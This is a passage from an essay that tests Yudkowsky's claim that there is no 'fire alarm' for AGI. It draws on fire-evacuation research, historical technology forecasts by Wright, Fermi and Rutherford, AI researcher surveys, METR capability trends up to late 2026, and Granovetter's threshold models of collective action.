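Grace also asks what the common knowledge is supposed to be about. She finds it most plausible that people take the bell to mean the risk is high enough to leave, though she still expects irritation and grumbling that there is no real fire. She sees problems with the other possibilities. It can't be common knowledge that there is a fire, because alarms so rarely mean one. If people commonly know only that an alarm is ringing, everyone still has to judge how serious that is and can still look too frightened. Common knowledge of a small risk, say 1%, would explain why people leave, but hardly anyone has an idea what risk an alarm indicates. If the common knowledge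 is just that leaving isn't embarrassing, somebody has to explain how the bell came to have that effect. If an alarm went off in her own house without any smoke, and she went outside and called the fire brigade, Grace would worry about looking silly to her housemates and wouldn't expect many of them to join her.

Part of this objection relies on too strict a standard. Common knowledge in the strict sense requires certainty at every step, but people can coordinate with much less. Ana needs only a better-than-even chance that Ben will follow her out. She would still have that if people occasionally ignored alarms, but not if the bell rang every week and everybody kept working. The filmed rerun was also a hard test because the companions were actors told not to react. Tweets from people who ignored an alarm don't show how many others left. The objection therefore depends on how often and how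 quickly ordinary people respond.

### What happens when the alarm rings

Guylène Proulx, a researcher at the National Research Council of Canada who studied this question for years, filmed drills in four apartment buildings of about 100 apartments each for *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm* (1994). The residents knew from a memo that a drill would take place that week. They began to leave anywhere from 30 seconds to more than 24 minutes after the alarm started. Most of those who heard it began to leave after about two and a half minutes.

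Proulx and the engineer Ken Richardson explained such delays in *Evacuation* (Canadian Consulting Engineer, 2002). People got dressed, gathered valuables, looked for children and pets, or checked the corridor. They were at home, many with their families, so fear of looking foolish in front of strangers is unlikely to explain most of the delay. According to the NRC's *Studying our Built Environment*, Proulx said people in burning buildings do their best with the information they have, and called the idea that office workers panic a "myth".

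In large buildings the response is worse. Proulx and Richardson wrote that occupants tend to ignore alarms of every type, mainly because so many are false. The problem was familiar enough by 2000 for Proulx to title a guide *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms*. Chris Jelenewicz adds in *Fire Alarm Doesn't Guarantee Building Occupants Will Evacuate* that some people don't hear the signal, don't recognise it or don't know what to do. Canada's building code requires a standard sound pattern meant to be unmistakable, but 94% of occupants didn't know the pattern or that it meant they should leave. When so few people understand the signal, it can hardly create common knowledge that it is time to leave.

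Proulx and Richardson think false alarms reduce people's response to later alarms, and recommend telling occupants afterwards why the alarm went off so that they regain confidence in it. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who thinks alarms work even though they are poor evidence of fire. If that fully explained the response, false alarms shouldn't have much effect on it, whereas people who treat an alarm as evidence would respond less after false ones. A defender could answer that false alarms also weaken the convention of leaving, because they teach people to expect their colleagues to stay seated. The research doesn't settle which explanation is right, and the size of the effect is also uncertain. May (2016), in *Building Occupant Evacuation Response to Multiple Perceived False Fire Alarms*, complained of a lack of information on how nuisance alarms affect people's attitudes to evacuating.

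Proulx and Richardson report that occupants take a spoken message most seriously when it comes from staff, in person or over the speakers, while recorded messages have proved ineffective and in some situations even dangerous. A recording over the same speakers is just as public as a live announcement, so if people left mainly because a warning was public, the two should work about equally well. Occupants seem to want somebody who knows what is happening and will take responsibility for telling them to leave.

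An airport staff member told a columnist for the NFPA Journal (2017), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, that alarms went off so often that porters ignored them unless they got a radio call confirming a real emergency. The radio call they acted on reached far fewer people than the alarm did.

People also keep watching each other after an alarm sounds, as Kinateder and Warren found. If the alarm had made it clear to their participants that leaving was acceptable, a bystander who stayed put should have influenced them much less.

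### The Woolworths fire

Writers on alarms often mention the fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester on 8 May 1979. The encyclopedia article *Woolworths Manchester fire* gives the usual version, that customers, mostly in the restaurant, refused to leave despite alarms, visible smoke and requests from staff. Grace repeats a claim that the victims died because they didn't want to leave before paying their bills, but is unsure how well supported it is.

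The death toll of ten is certain, as the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, confirmed it to Parliament (Hansard, 1980), but the explanation for the deaths is much less certain. According to the forensic investigators Burgoynes, once stock in a temporary storage area was alight, smoke took about two minutes to form a layer two metres deep under the ceiling of the whole second floor, including the restaurant. People were already leaving the restaurant by then. Toxic smoke overcame nine customers, who died very close to an escape staircase, and an employee died nearby. The Fire Brigades Union (FBU) says the employee, Cyril Baldwin, was trying to rescue shoppers, and blames the deaths on fumes from furniture stuffed with polyurethane foam.

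Ordinary delay is enough to explain the deaths, since the residents in Proulx's drills typically took longer to set off than the smoke took to spread across that floor. Some diners may well have lingered, and in a fire this fast even half a minute could have killed them. There is better evidence of diners refusing to leave at another Woolworths, in Colchester, which burned down in 1973. The Woolworths Museum, a website on the company's history, says that some restaurant customers there refused to leave even when they could see flames, and one elderly lady insisted on finishing the pot of tea she had paid for.

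### Other ways an alarm can work

Grace suspects that fire alarms mostly work by alerting people who haven't noticed a fire, such as those who are asleep or in another part of the building. The death rates are consistent with this. Fire Fighting in Canada's *Report issued by NFPA on waking effectiveness of smoke alarms* (2007) gives a 40% to 50% lower chance of dying in a fire where there are smoke alarms. Homes with alarms may also be safer in other ways, so alarms may not explain the whole difference. Grace also recalls seeing figures in which most people who died in fires were awake, which puzzled her, but she couldn't find them again. Still, an alarm that wakes someone who lives alone is useful even though embarrassment in front of others plays no part.

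An alarm also gives a cautious person evidence to point to besides her own judgement. Grace thinks people often find her foolish when she smells smoke and gets up to look for a fire. If an alarm had gone off, the same search would seem reasonable. She compares this to a hypochondriac with a pulse oximeter, whose friends may doubt his feelings but can read the number for themselves. Of her mechanisms, this is the closest to Yudkowsky's, because it reduces embarrassment. But it doesn't require everybody to hear the same thing at the same time, and one piece of evidence can be a little more convincing than another. In 2021 she thought it was already easier to say "have you seen GPT-3 though?" (an OpenAI language model) than to say that AI seemed scary.

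The excuse to leave doesn't have to be evidence of danger. Someone whose frail mother insists on going outside at the first whiff of smoke can leave to look after her. Grace predicts that free beer outside would work too. She suggests that the host of a crowded party during the pandemic put the drinks outdoors, so guests who are nervous about infection have an excuse to go out.

Authority is probably more important in practice. Grace has mostly seen people obey alarms in schools and student dormitories, where they know they are "supposed to leave" and that staying could mean an argument with the university police. Going outside then shows obedience rather than fear. The people giving the orders don't have to look frightened either, because they are following a protocol written far away and long before any smoke. Proulx and Richardson's findings on live announcements fit this well, as does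 Grace's second film, in which people who had sat through the alarm readily responded to a person in a vest.

An order also settles what people should do. Even when everyone agrees that a danger is real, some will want to take a look while others want to jump out of the window, and each group can judge the other. A building has an assembly point and a rule about using it. People could agree that it was time to act on AI and still argue over whether that meant more research, new laws or a complete halt.

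People can also commit in advance to leaving if an alarm rings. Someone who says she isn't worried about the smoke but will go outside if the alarm rings has a reason to leave when it does, and shows little fear by leaving. Grace doubts that this explains much about how alarms get people out of buildings, but thinks some people plan to respond to AI in a similar way.

Finally, fire alarms are painfully loud. Grace once had to leave an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that she stopped worrying about fire, but she still remembers the noise with horror. Noise that unpleasant makes even people who aren't afraid want to leave, so leaving doesn't show that someone is afraid.

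### How much of the argument depends on alarms

Grace concludes that most of these mechanisms work gradually. A few people may come to think a worry slightly more reasonable, or five friends may learn that they all find the same evidence persuasive, and each change makes caution a little easier. She sees no need for the helpful factors to arrive together in one event. The butcher-and-baker results support her, because about half of the participants cooperated with less than common knowledge, even though in theory its absence can keep a pair from cooperating. Authority is a partial exception, since an order to evacuate is fairly abrupt, but it depends on somebody having the standing to give it, not on everyone reaching the same conclusion at once.

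One can accept all this and still think Grace has made the situation look worse. If hardly any dangers come with a natural alarm, people usually face new ones without a signal they all understand. Such signals are expensive to create, and few people will pay for one against a disaster that has never happened. The evacuation research strengthens this reply, because many occupants don't move even in buildings with detectors, drills, wardens and legal codes. A worrying result from an AI laboratory comes with much less of this support. But the reply doesn't show that people without a shared signal will fail to act in time. Judging that requires looking at how societies have dealt with other dangers that came without one.

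Even if Yudkowsky is wrong about how fire alarms work in buildings, his prediction that there will be no such alarm for AI can still be right, because it rests on his view that people can always explain away a machine's success. His advice not to wait for an alarm would also still hold. But he could no longer infer from the lack of an alarm that people will generally fail to act, since people often leave buildings for reasons other than an alarm that lets everyone leave without embarrassment.

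The difference matters to someone who is putting off a decision about AI until the danger is obvious to everyone. Yudkowsky would tell that person to act now. Grace thinks the lack of an alarm is not in itself a reason to act immediately, and would advise them to judge the current evidence, allow for the likelihood that they and the people around them are too relaxed about the danger, and reassess as more evidence comes in.

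## Can people tell when a new technology is close?

Grace's advice to reassess as more evidence comes in is useful only if the evidence can show how near AGI is. Yudkowsky thought it could show very little until the end, because even the people building a technology often can't tell that it is about to work. In 2017 he had little evidence besides history and the prevailing attitudes in the field. Researchers have since begun to measure AI progress, and their measurements have led many specialists to expect AGI sooner, though specialists still disagree about the timing.

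### Why Yudkowsky expected no agreed sign

In his view, an expert who says an invention is fifty years away usually means only that she can't see how to do it, which feels the same to her whether the invention is fifty years away or two. Historians can pick out the events that led to a breakthrough, but at the time those events were mixed in with many others that led nowhere.

People outside the leading project know even less. A technology arrives when somebody first has all the pieces, so its date depends on what the most advanced people in the field know, but most people forecast from the average level of knowledge. When the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, a colleague who didn't know about the project could still have thought such a thing was decades away. Big projects tend to leak, so seeing no sign of a breakthrough is some evidence that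 there hasn't been one, but it is weak evidence if the project has reasons to keep quiet.

Yudkowsky also warned against judging how far off AGI is by how hard the work is today. He asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go for a single computer-science graduate with modern tools to match, in a week, anything the whole field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. A researcher who thinks AGI must be far off because her own project is laborious is assuming that her tools won't improve before it arrives.

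Finally, he suspected that many confident forecasts weren't based on any reasoning about future progress. At one conference, most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was 50% or 60%, and within months a program had reached about 70%.

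Programs reached 90% in 2019, apparently some months after the two years ended, so the panellist was probably right. Yudkowsky cared more about the silence. He thought that people who know what AI can't do in ten years should be able to give plenty of examples of what it can't do in two. This is a little unfair, because he had asked for the least impressive example, which requires finding the exact limit of what is possible. A person can be sure that July will be warmer than January without being able to say which day next week will be the warmest. But the silence does suggest that the panellists were not working from a detailed picture of how the field would develop. People who are confident that AGI is near could fail the same test.

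### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Yudkowsky's historical evidence is mostly about flight and nuclear energy. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He was telling the story at his own expense seven years later, so the number may be inexact. When he made the forecast, the brothers had just spent a discouraging summer with a glider that produced much less lift than they had calculated. That winter they built a wind tunnel and got better figures. The forecast seems to have reflected their difficulties that summer, and Yudkowsky thinks such forecasts usually come about this way.

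Events after the first flights in 1903 are better evidence for his point about peak knowledge. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* reports that by October 1905 the Wrights could stay up for half an hour at a time and fly figures of eight, yet the press and public still didn't know of them. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to the engineer, Wright (1908) complained that the real difficulty was convincing army officials that an aeroplane could be practical, and that the troubles of French experimenters were adding to the officials' doubts. Orville later recalled that people generally thought flight impossible, according to Smithsonian's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*.

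The officials had some excuse, because the Wright brothers, worried about spies, stopped flying in October 1905 and did not fly again until 1908. Outsiders could not tell how far the technology had come, partly because its inventors were hiding it.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Yudkowsky writes that Fermi "voiced 90% confidence" in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. The story comes from *Reminiscences* (1968), a transcript of tapes that the physicist Leo Szilard recorded some two decades after the event. In January 1939, soon after news of nuclear fission reached New York, Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. His colleague Isidor Rabi passed this on to Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission would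 release neutrons and so allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi answered that this was not remote if they might die of it.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic is fair, because giving something a 10% chance of happening means giving it a 90% chance of not happening. But "90% confidence" makes Fermi's quick answer to a colleague's question sound carefully considered. The figure also comes from one man's memory, although an earlier typed transcript, *America 1938 through November 1940*, has the exchange in almost the same words. And a single case can't show that Fermi judged badly, because events that people rightly give a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

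Fermi was doubtful because he thought a splitting uranium nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons to keep a reaction going, as the historian Spencer Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). By 24 February a science news service was quoting him as saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible, which is consistent with giving it a 10% chance. He went on to test his doubt, and by mid-March his group and Szilard's had both found the neutrons. They estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction seem barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5. That month Fermi told the US Navy that uranium might yield either a controlled reaction or an explosion, according to *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of Henry Smyth's official 1945 history of the bomb project. Smyth adds that even in the summer of 1940 nobody could say whether a chain reaction was achievable.

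This doesn't fit a later account, *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It says Fermi "remained a skeptic almost until the moment" the reactor ran. Fermi took longer to believe in a bomb than in a reactor. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) puts his change of mind about two years after his argument with Szilard, and mentions a visitor in spring 1941 who found him interested only in whether a reactor would work.

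Weart's explanation of why physicists doubted a bomb supports Yudkowsky's argument better than the "Nuts!" story does, because it shows experts judging the known route correctly without allowing for unknown ones. Niels Bohr and the leading French group also thought an atomic bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all. They were right about the bomb they had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. But hardly anyone had yet thought seriously about separating the rare isotope uranium-235, and nobody had discovered plutonium. In spring 1940, physicists saw that a bomb might be made from either.

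The same transcript contains an even better example, which Yudkowsky doesn't use. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and had patented the idea. He hoped for them more than any other physicist did. On 21 December 1938, after years of searching for a suitable element, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Two chemists in Berlin had found the evidence for fission that same month. Szilard heard about it in January and cancelled his letter.

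### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Yudkowsky thinks Rutherford said this because he had to split atoms laboriously by hand.

Rutherford's remark was reasonable in context. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, points out that he was discussing bombarding atoms with a beam of protons, which is a hopeless way to get energy. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* adds that he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal". But he was less careful elsewhere. Szilard's editors quote a statement from Rutherford's biography that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent.

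Rutherford may not have meant his remarks as a forecast. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapons that would follow. If Jenkin is right, an insider hid what he suspected, and outsiders who relied on the leading expert's public opinion were misled for a different reason than the one Yudkowsky gives. Szilard read about the speech in the newspapers, thought about it as he walked around London, and had the idea of a neutron chain reaction while crossing a street.

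### Do three cases show a pattern?

Yudkowsky's three cases all involve experts who doubted that a technology was close shortly before it arrived. Because he chose them for that outcome, they can't show how often experts are taken by surprise. Many other people correctly said that flight was decades away, and others expected technologies much too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

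Yudkowsky grants that people who said a technology was fifty years away were sometimes right, and claims only that they could not tell when they were right. That claim requires only that well-informed people are sometimes as doubtful two years before a breakthrough as they were decades earlier, and the Wright and Szilard cases show that this can happen. His further claim, that technologies usually arrive this way, needs a wider sample.

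*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020), from AI Impacts, where Grace works, looked for sudden jumps in more than thirty technological trends, many of them chosen because a jump seemed likely. It found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. One was the first atomic bombs, measured by explosive power per kilogram. So enormous jumps do occur, but they seem to be uncommon even where people look for them, and nuclear weapons are an extreme case to generalise from. The study only partly answers the question because it measured breaks in trends and not what experts expected, and even a steady trend can surprise people who aren't watching it.

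Accurate forecasts also exist, but they are hard to recognise in advance. Shortly before the First World War, H. G. Wells published a novel in which scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933. The actual discovery came within about a year of that date. Szilard read the book in 1932 and was impressed, but he reasonably took it for fiction.

### Always twenty rolls away

Yudkowsky expected that until very shortly before AGI arrived, people would remain about as uncertain of its timing as they were in 2017. Even perfect forecasters could be that uncertain, so his prediction doesn't imply that people forecast badly.

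Suppose a player rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, and let E be the expected number of rolls. She makes one roll, and 19 times out of 20 she is then back where she started, so E = 1 + (19/20)E, which gives E = 20. Each roll is independent, so after thirty rolls without a 1 she should still expect twenty more, and the same is true just before the roll that ends the game. She knows in advance that her last estimate will be nineteen rolls too high, but she can't correct it because she doesn't know which estimate will be the last.

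If each breakthrough had a one-in-twenty chance of being the last one needed for AGI, reaching AGI would be like rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Researchers would make real progress, but after each breakthrough that wasn't the last, they would still need twenty more on average. The expected wait could even grow for someone who doesn't know how many sides the die has, because each roll that fails to show a 1 is a reason to suspect a larger die.

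If a crew is building a twenty-kilometre road at one kilometre a month, then after fifteen months it can expect to finish in five more. Bad weather may delay the work, but anyone walking past can see the progress, and two people who measure the completed stretch separately will get similar answers. To predict the finishing date from the crew's speed, though, they also have to know how long the finished road will be.

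Suppose developing a technology is like rolling a die once a year until a six comes up. The expected finishing date then becomes a year later with every year that passes without a six. If development is more like travelling a road of known length at a steady speed, the expected date stays the same and the wait shrinks. If forecasts of AGI have mostly kept to the same date or moved earlier, the die is a poor model of what forecasters believe, though they could all be wrong.

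### What surveys of researchers can tell

Yudkowsky took much of his evidence about "no models" from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences. Some were asked when it would be possible to build machines that could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years. Others, chosen at random, were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance within 44 years.

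An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can also do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but the researchers put it 77 years later. Yudkowsky concluded that they had no way to estimate these dates and gave numbers influenced by what seemed respectable to say. Question order may also explain the gap. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for four particular jobs, and then for a job they thought would be especially hard to automate. They may have chosen a distant date for all occupations to stay consistent with those answers. Either way, the order and wording of the questions changed the answer by decades, which shouldn't happen to people who have a settled view.

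The gap was still there when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The respondents put the 50% point for tasks at 2047 and for occupations at 2116. The changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves. The date for tasks had been about 2060 in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the wait had shrunk by roughly a year every year. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. Respondents to the later surveys had seen much more capable language models. They weren't just repeating "fifty years", though they may not have known how to turn what they saw into a date.

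### What the trends showed in late 2026

The closest thing to a measurement of progress toward advanced AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would pass a working month of 167 hours in nine or ten months, and a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years.

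People have already used the trend to make forecasts that can be checked. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January prediction of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March she thought this much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. The November figure is close to her original prediction. The comparison isn't clean, because METR had changed the tasks, but a simple extrapolation did about as well as a specialist's revised view.

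The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Epoch reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous high. The index is useful for ranking models and noticing changes of pace. But a point on it doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in what a model can do, so nobody can use it to work out how many points are left before AGI.

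METR's look inside Anthropic in October 2026 bears more directly on Yudkowsky's question about peak knowledge. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The speed-up surprised the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this under a 4% chance by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down.

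Some of the most attentive and least complacent outsiders had missed what was happening inside one laboratory, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. They found out within weeks because Anthropic let METR in, but what they learned was limited. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at Anthropic were also very unsure how to read it, which suggests that even the people with the most knowledge can't see clearly what is happening.

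Leading figures in AI now say publicly that AGI may be only a few years away. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. Digg reported on 25 November that his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Minimal AGI means a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is a lower bar than Hassabis's standard of the full range of human abilities.

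In 2011, Legg already gave even odds that AGI would arrive by 2028. He has kept to that date for fifteen years, so his estimate of the remaining wait has shrunk from seventeen years to about one. This would be an impressive counterexample to Yudkowsky if AGI does arrive on time. But it hasn't arrived yet, and anyone who picks a date and sticks to it will show the same shrinking wait, whether or not they know anything about when AGI will arrive.

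### Two markers that have fallen

In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined what sceptics would say in the last years before AGI. They would point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation with a human.

AI systems now do both. The Record reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results in lattice cryptography that one of its internal Claude models had found. The proofs were machine-checked. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to play a character. The participants picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes of small talk is an easy test, but more than a billion people now use AI, many for long and detailed discussions.

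Yudkowsky chose these markers as things that would still be missing when AGI was close, so by his reasoning their arrival should be alarming. Their arrival hasn't settled the argument, because sceptics now point to other markers. Yudkowsky would say he expected this, but the sceptics have good reasons for some of their new markers.

### The case for slower change

The best of these reasons concerns how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to success, works well when a computer can check the answer. It has driven much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to work where success is vague or takes years to show, such as choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and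 mathematics, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way. If AGI depends mainly on the abilities that are hard to train, the trend lines accurately describe the progress made so far but leave out abilities that developers have hardly begun to improve.

METR's own tests give this some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. METR had been cautious about its measure from the start, writing in 2025 that models couldn't reliably do even a remote assistant's job and that it was unclear how rising scores corresponded to real-world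 impact. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic.

Ramez Naam makes the strongest quantitative argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He takes the length of task that models complete 80% of the time and compares the figure extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. The extrapolated figure is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Work inside a company is messier than a benchmark, with unclear goals and missing information, and models handle it much less well.

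A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening. If that continued, AGI could be much further off than the benchmarks suggest. But this is only four months of data from one company, and staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down.

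Some evidence also suggests that judgement has not stalled. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, though from a lower level. And an AI doesn't need good judgement about everything to speed up a company's research. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is even roughly right, models that can't design a useful evaluation are already helping people build better models considerably faster. A reasonable person could still expect AGI to take ten years or more. In 2017 she could have pointed to the general difficulty of the problem, but now she has to argue that the measured trends will slow or that they miss something essential.

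### Measurement without agreement

Naam and Lifland both read METR's work closely and agree that AI is improving fast, but they disagree about where that progress will end and which numbers matter. Lifland's group thinks the speed of research inside a leading company is the best guide to what comes next, while Naam would look at the length of the tasks that staff can safely hand over to AI. They couldn't settle this by measuring either one more precisely.

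The evidence therefore counts against the bolder claim that Grace found in Yudkowsky's essay, that the uncertainty of 2017 would stay largely the same until AGI. Outsiders can now follow much of the progress, and many have changed their forecasts in response. Yudkowsky thought that even shortly before AGI, it might only be acceptable to say it was ten years away, but Hassabis says two to three. Either people have become willing to say such things earlier than Yudkowsky expected, or AGI is very close, or both.

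His narrower claim, that every sign short of AGI itself will be open to dispute, has held up so far. A time horizon of a month or a year wouldn't necessarily change that, since a sceptic could still reply that the tasks were unusually easy to check. Sometimes the sceptic would be right, so better measurements can lead a careful person to expect AGI sooner without creating the common knowledge that a fire alarm requires.

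## Do societies act on a danger before the evidence is decisive?

If people can argue about every sign of AGI, as Yudkowsky expects, it matters greatly whether societies can act on signs that are still in dispute. Grace thinks they often do. In her view, people wait for evidence to accumulate, for discussion to grow more serious, and for a few brave individuals to call the problem early and put up with the embarrassment, while hardly anyone waits for a fire alarm. Some dangers of the past century fit this account well and others don't, and the difference seems to depend more on how much people had to give up to act than on how good the evidence was.

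### How concern grows in a group

In Grace's experience, when a group smells smoke, people usually talk about it rather than sit in silence. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another wonders if it is smoke, a third gets up to look, and a fourth mentions that there is a lot of dry grass in the next room. Each person shows a little concern, sees how the others react, and then shows more or less, until the group is either worried or reassured.

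The same process can make a group less worried. Grace was once standing in a city square abroad with some colleagues when they heard an extremely loud bang. People glanced around, joked about it and changed the subject, while she secretly looked for news on her phone. She suspects that people were joking to test the others' reactions. If somebody had answered a joke seriously, the group might have become alarmed, but people answered each joke with another, and the more worried people relaxed.

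Embarrassment slows this process because people play down their first reports, which makes them easy to dismiss. They get around this by raising a concern tentatively at first. For example, someone might mention a worry to her boyfriend as a joke, admit that she half means it when he doesn't laugh, and raise it with friends once the two of them agree. Grace thinks people do the same with AI. A person who would hate to sound like a feverish techno-optimist can still wonder aloud whether image recognition might be misused, and can say a little more next time if people respond well.

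The first person to leave the building risks her reputation if there is no fire. The people still inside may think she is silly, but her leaving also gives them a new reason to believe there is a fire, and anyone who follows her won't be alone outside. If the fire takes a long time to become obvious, those who left and those who stayed may become rival groups that like their own members and scorn the other group's.

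Once people have split into camps over a danger, worrying about it can win approval. Grace imagines a country in which the fear that there are too many frogs is associated with the yellow party. When a loyal yellow voices this fear, her friends applaud and only the greens, whose opinion she doesn't value, mock her. Camps can therefore explain why so many people are loudly afraid of things on thin evidence, which the smoke experiment can't. But Grace expects that camps also make it harder for everybody to eventually share the worry, since a green who starts to worry about frogs now has to side with the yellows.

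Grace admits that all this "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and says in a footnote that she suspects people will agree to act on AI too late. She disagrees with Yudkowsky about the cause. Only an alarm will help if people are paralysed until one rings, but if they are merely slow, anything that speeds up the conversation is useful.

### A hundred people in a square

Granovetter (1978) formalized this kind of process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. His main example is a riot, but he also mentions leaving a boring lecture and helping in an emergency. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will. At that number, acting starts to look better to her than holding back, so her threshold reflects everything she stands to gain or lose, including embarrassment.

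Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to act, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have acted. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still acts, but nobody follows because everybody else is waiting for at least two people. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

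Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or less. If x people have acted so far, F(x) people will have acted after the next round. The number who have acted grows as long as F(x) is greater than x, and stops growing once the two are equal. In the first crowd, F(x) is always x + 1, so there is always one more person ready to join. In the second crowd, F(1) is 1, so only one person acts.

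This supports Grace, because everyone in the first crowd acted without an alarm. Nobody learned anything new about the danger, and the average person wanted to see about 50 others go first. A small change would be enough to make the second crowd act too. If mildly worrying news lowers everybody's threshold by one, the two people who were waiting for two others will now follow one, and everyone else will follow them. The same happens if either of those two becomes willing to act alone. A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would lower every threshold to zero, which is far more than either crowd requires.

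But the model also shows that a group of willing people can fail to act. In the second crowd, 99 people stand still, and an observer would conclude that they don't care. Chance alone can cause this. Granovetter imagines drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large city where thresholds are spread evenly. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody with a threshold of zero, so nobody acts. Another 14% or so contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of one, so only that person acts. In about half of the crowds drawn from the same city, at most one person acts.

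A small change in how much people's thresholds vary can also have a large effect. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people act when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone acts when it is slightly higher. So concern could spread through a profession for years with little visible result before most of its members suddenly acted, and an outside observer couldn't tell whether that was about to happen.

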